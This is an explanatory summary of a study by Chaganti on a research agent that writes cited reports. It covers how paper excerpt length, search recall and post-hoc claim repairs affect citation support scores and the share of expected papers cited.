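Showing the model more of each paper made its claims better supported but didn't help it cite more of the expected papers. With 1,500 characters of each paper, its claims were equally well supported whether it had the expected papers or those from the agent's own search. A second verifier also showed a clear improvement with more text, but a slightly larger final gap, with support at 65% for the expected papers and 61% for the agent's own search.

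Chaganti traces the missing papers with a simple formula:

share of expected papers cited = share that the search found × share of those that the agent cited

The search found 43.2% of the expected papers, and the agent cited about 92% of those, or roughly 40% of all the expected papers. Most of the papers it failed to cite therefore never reached the model. Researchers can separate search failures from citation failures here because the collection is frozen and has a complete list of expected sources. On the live web, they couldn't calculate the percentage found by the search without knowing every paper it should have found.

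With 400 characters per paper, the choice of score determines which version of the agent looks better. The version with its own search had a higher share of supported claims, 44.6% against 36.7%. Chaganti also multiplies the support score by the share of expected papers cited, and on this combined score the version with the expected papers did better, 0.225 against 0.179. Both scores cover the same questions, but they compare two versions of one agent, and the combined score doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

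In the table, the agent cited only about 60% of the expected papers even when it received all of them. Perfect search would therefore recover about 20 of the 60 percentage points missing at 1,500 characters, and the other 40 would depend on what the agent does with the papers. This suggests that, contrary to Chaganti's conclusion, better search is not the only remaining way to improve the combined score once the model sees enough of each paper. A length limit on the reports may partly explain the low citation rate, since citing 18 papers takes space.

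The support score also leaves out sentences without citations, which made up 51% to 64% of the reports. The extra characters may have helped partly because they came from later in the paper. The model always read from the beginning, so 400 characters might cover only the title and the start of the abstract, while 1,500 could reach the results.

In a separate test with shorter reports, Chaganti tried removing unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations. The share of supported claims rose from 43.7% to between 65.9% and 68.9%, but the share of expected papers cited fell from 38.5% to between 26.7% and 29.9%. Judged by the support score alone, these repairs look like a large improvement, even though the reports lost between a fifth and a third of the expected papers they had cited.
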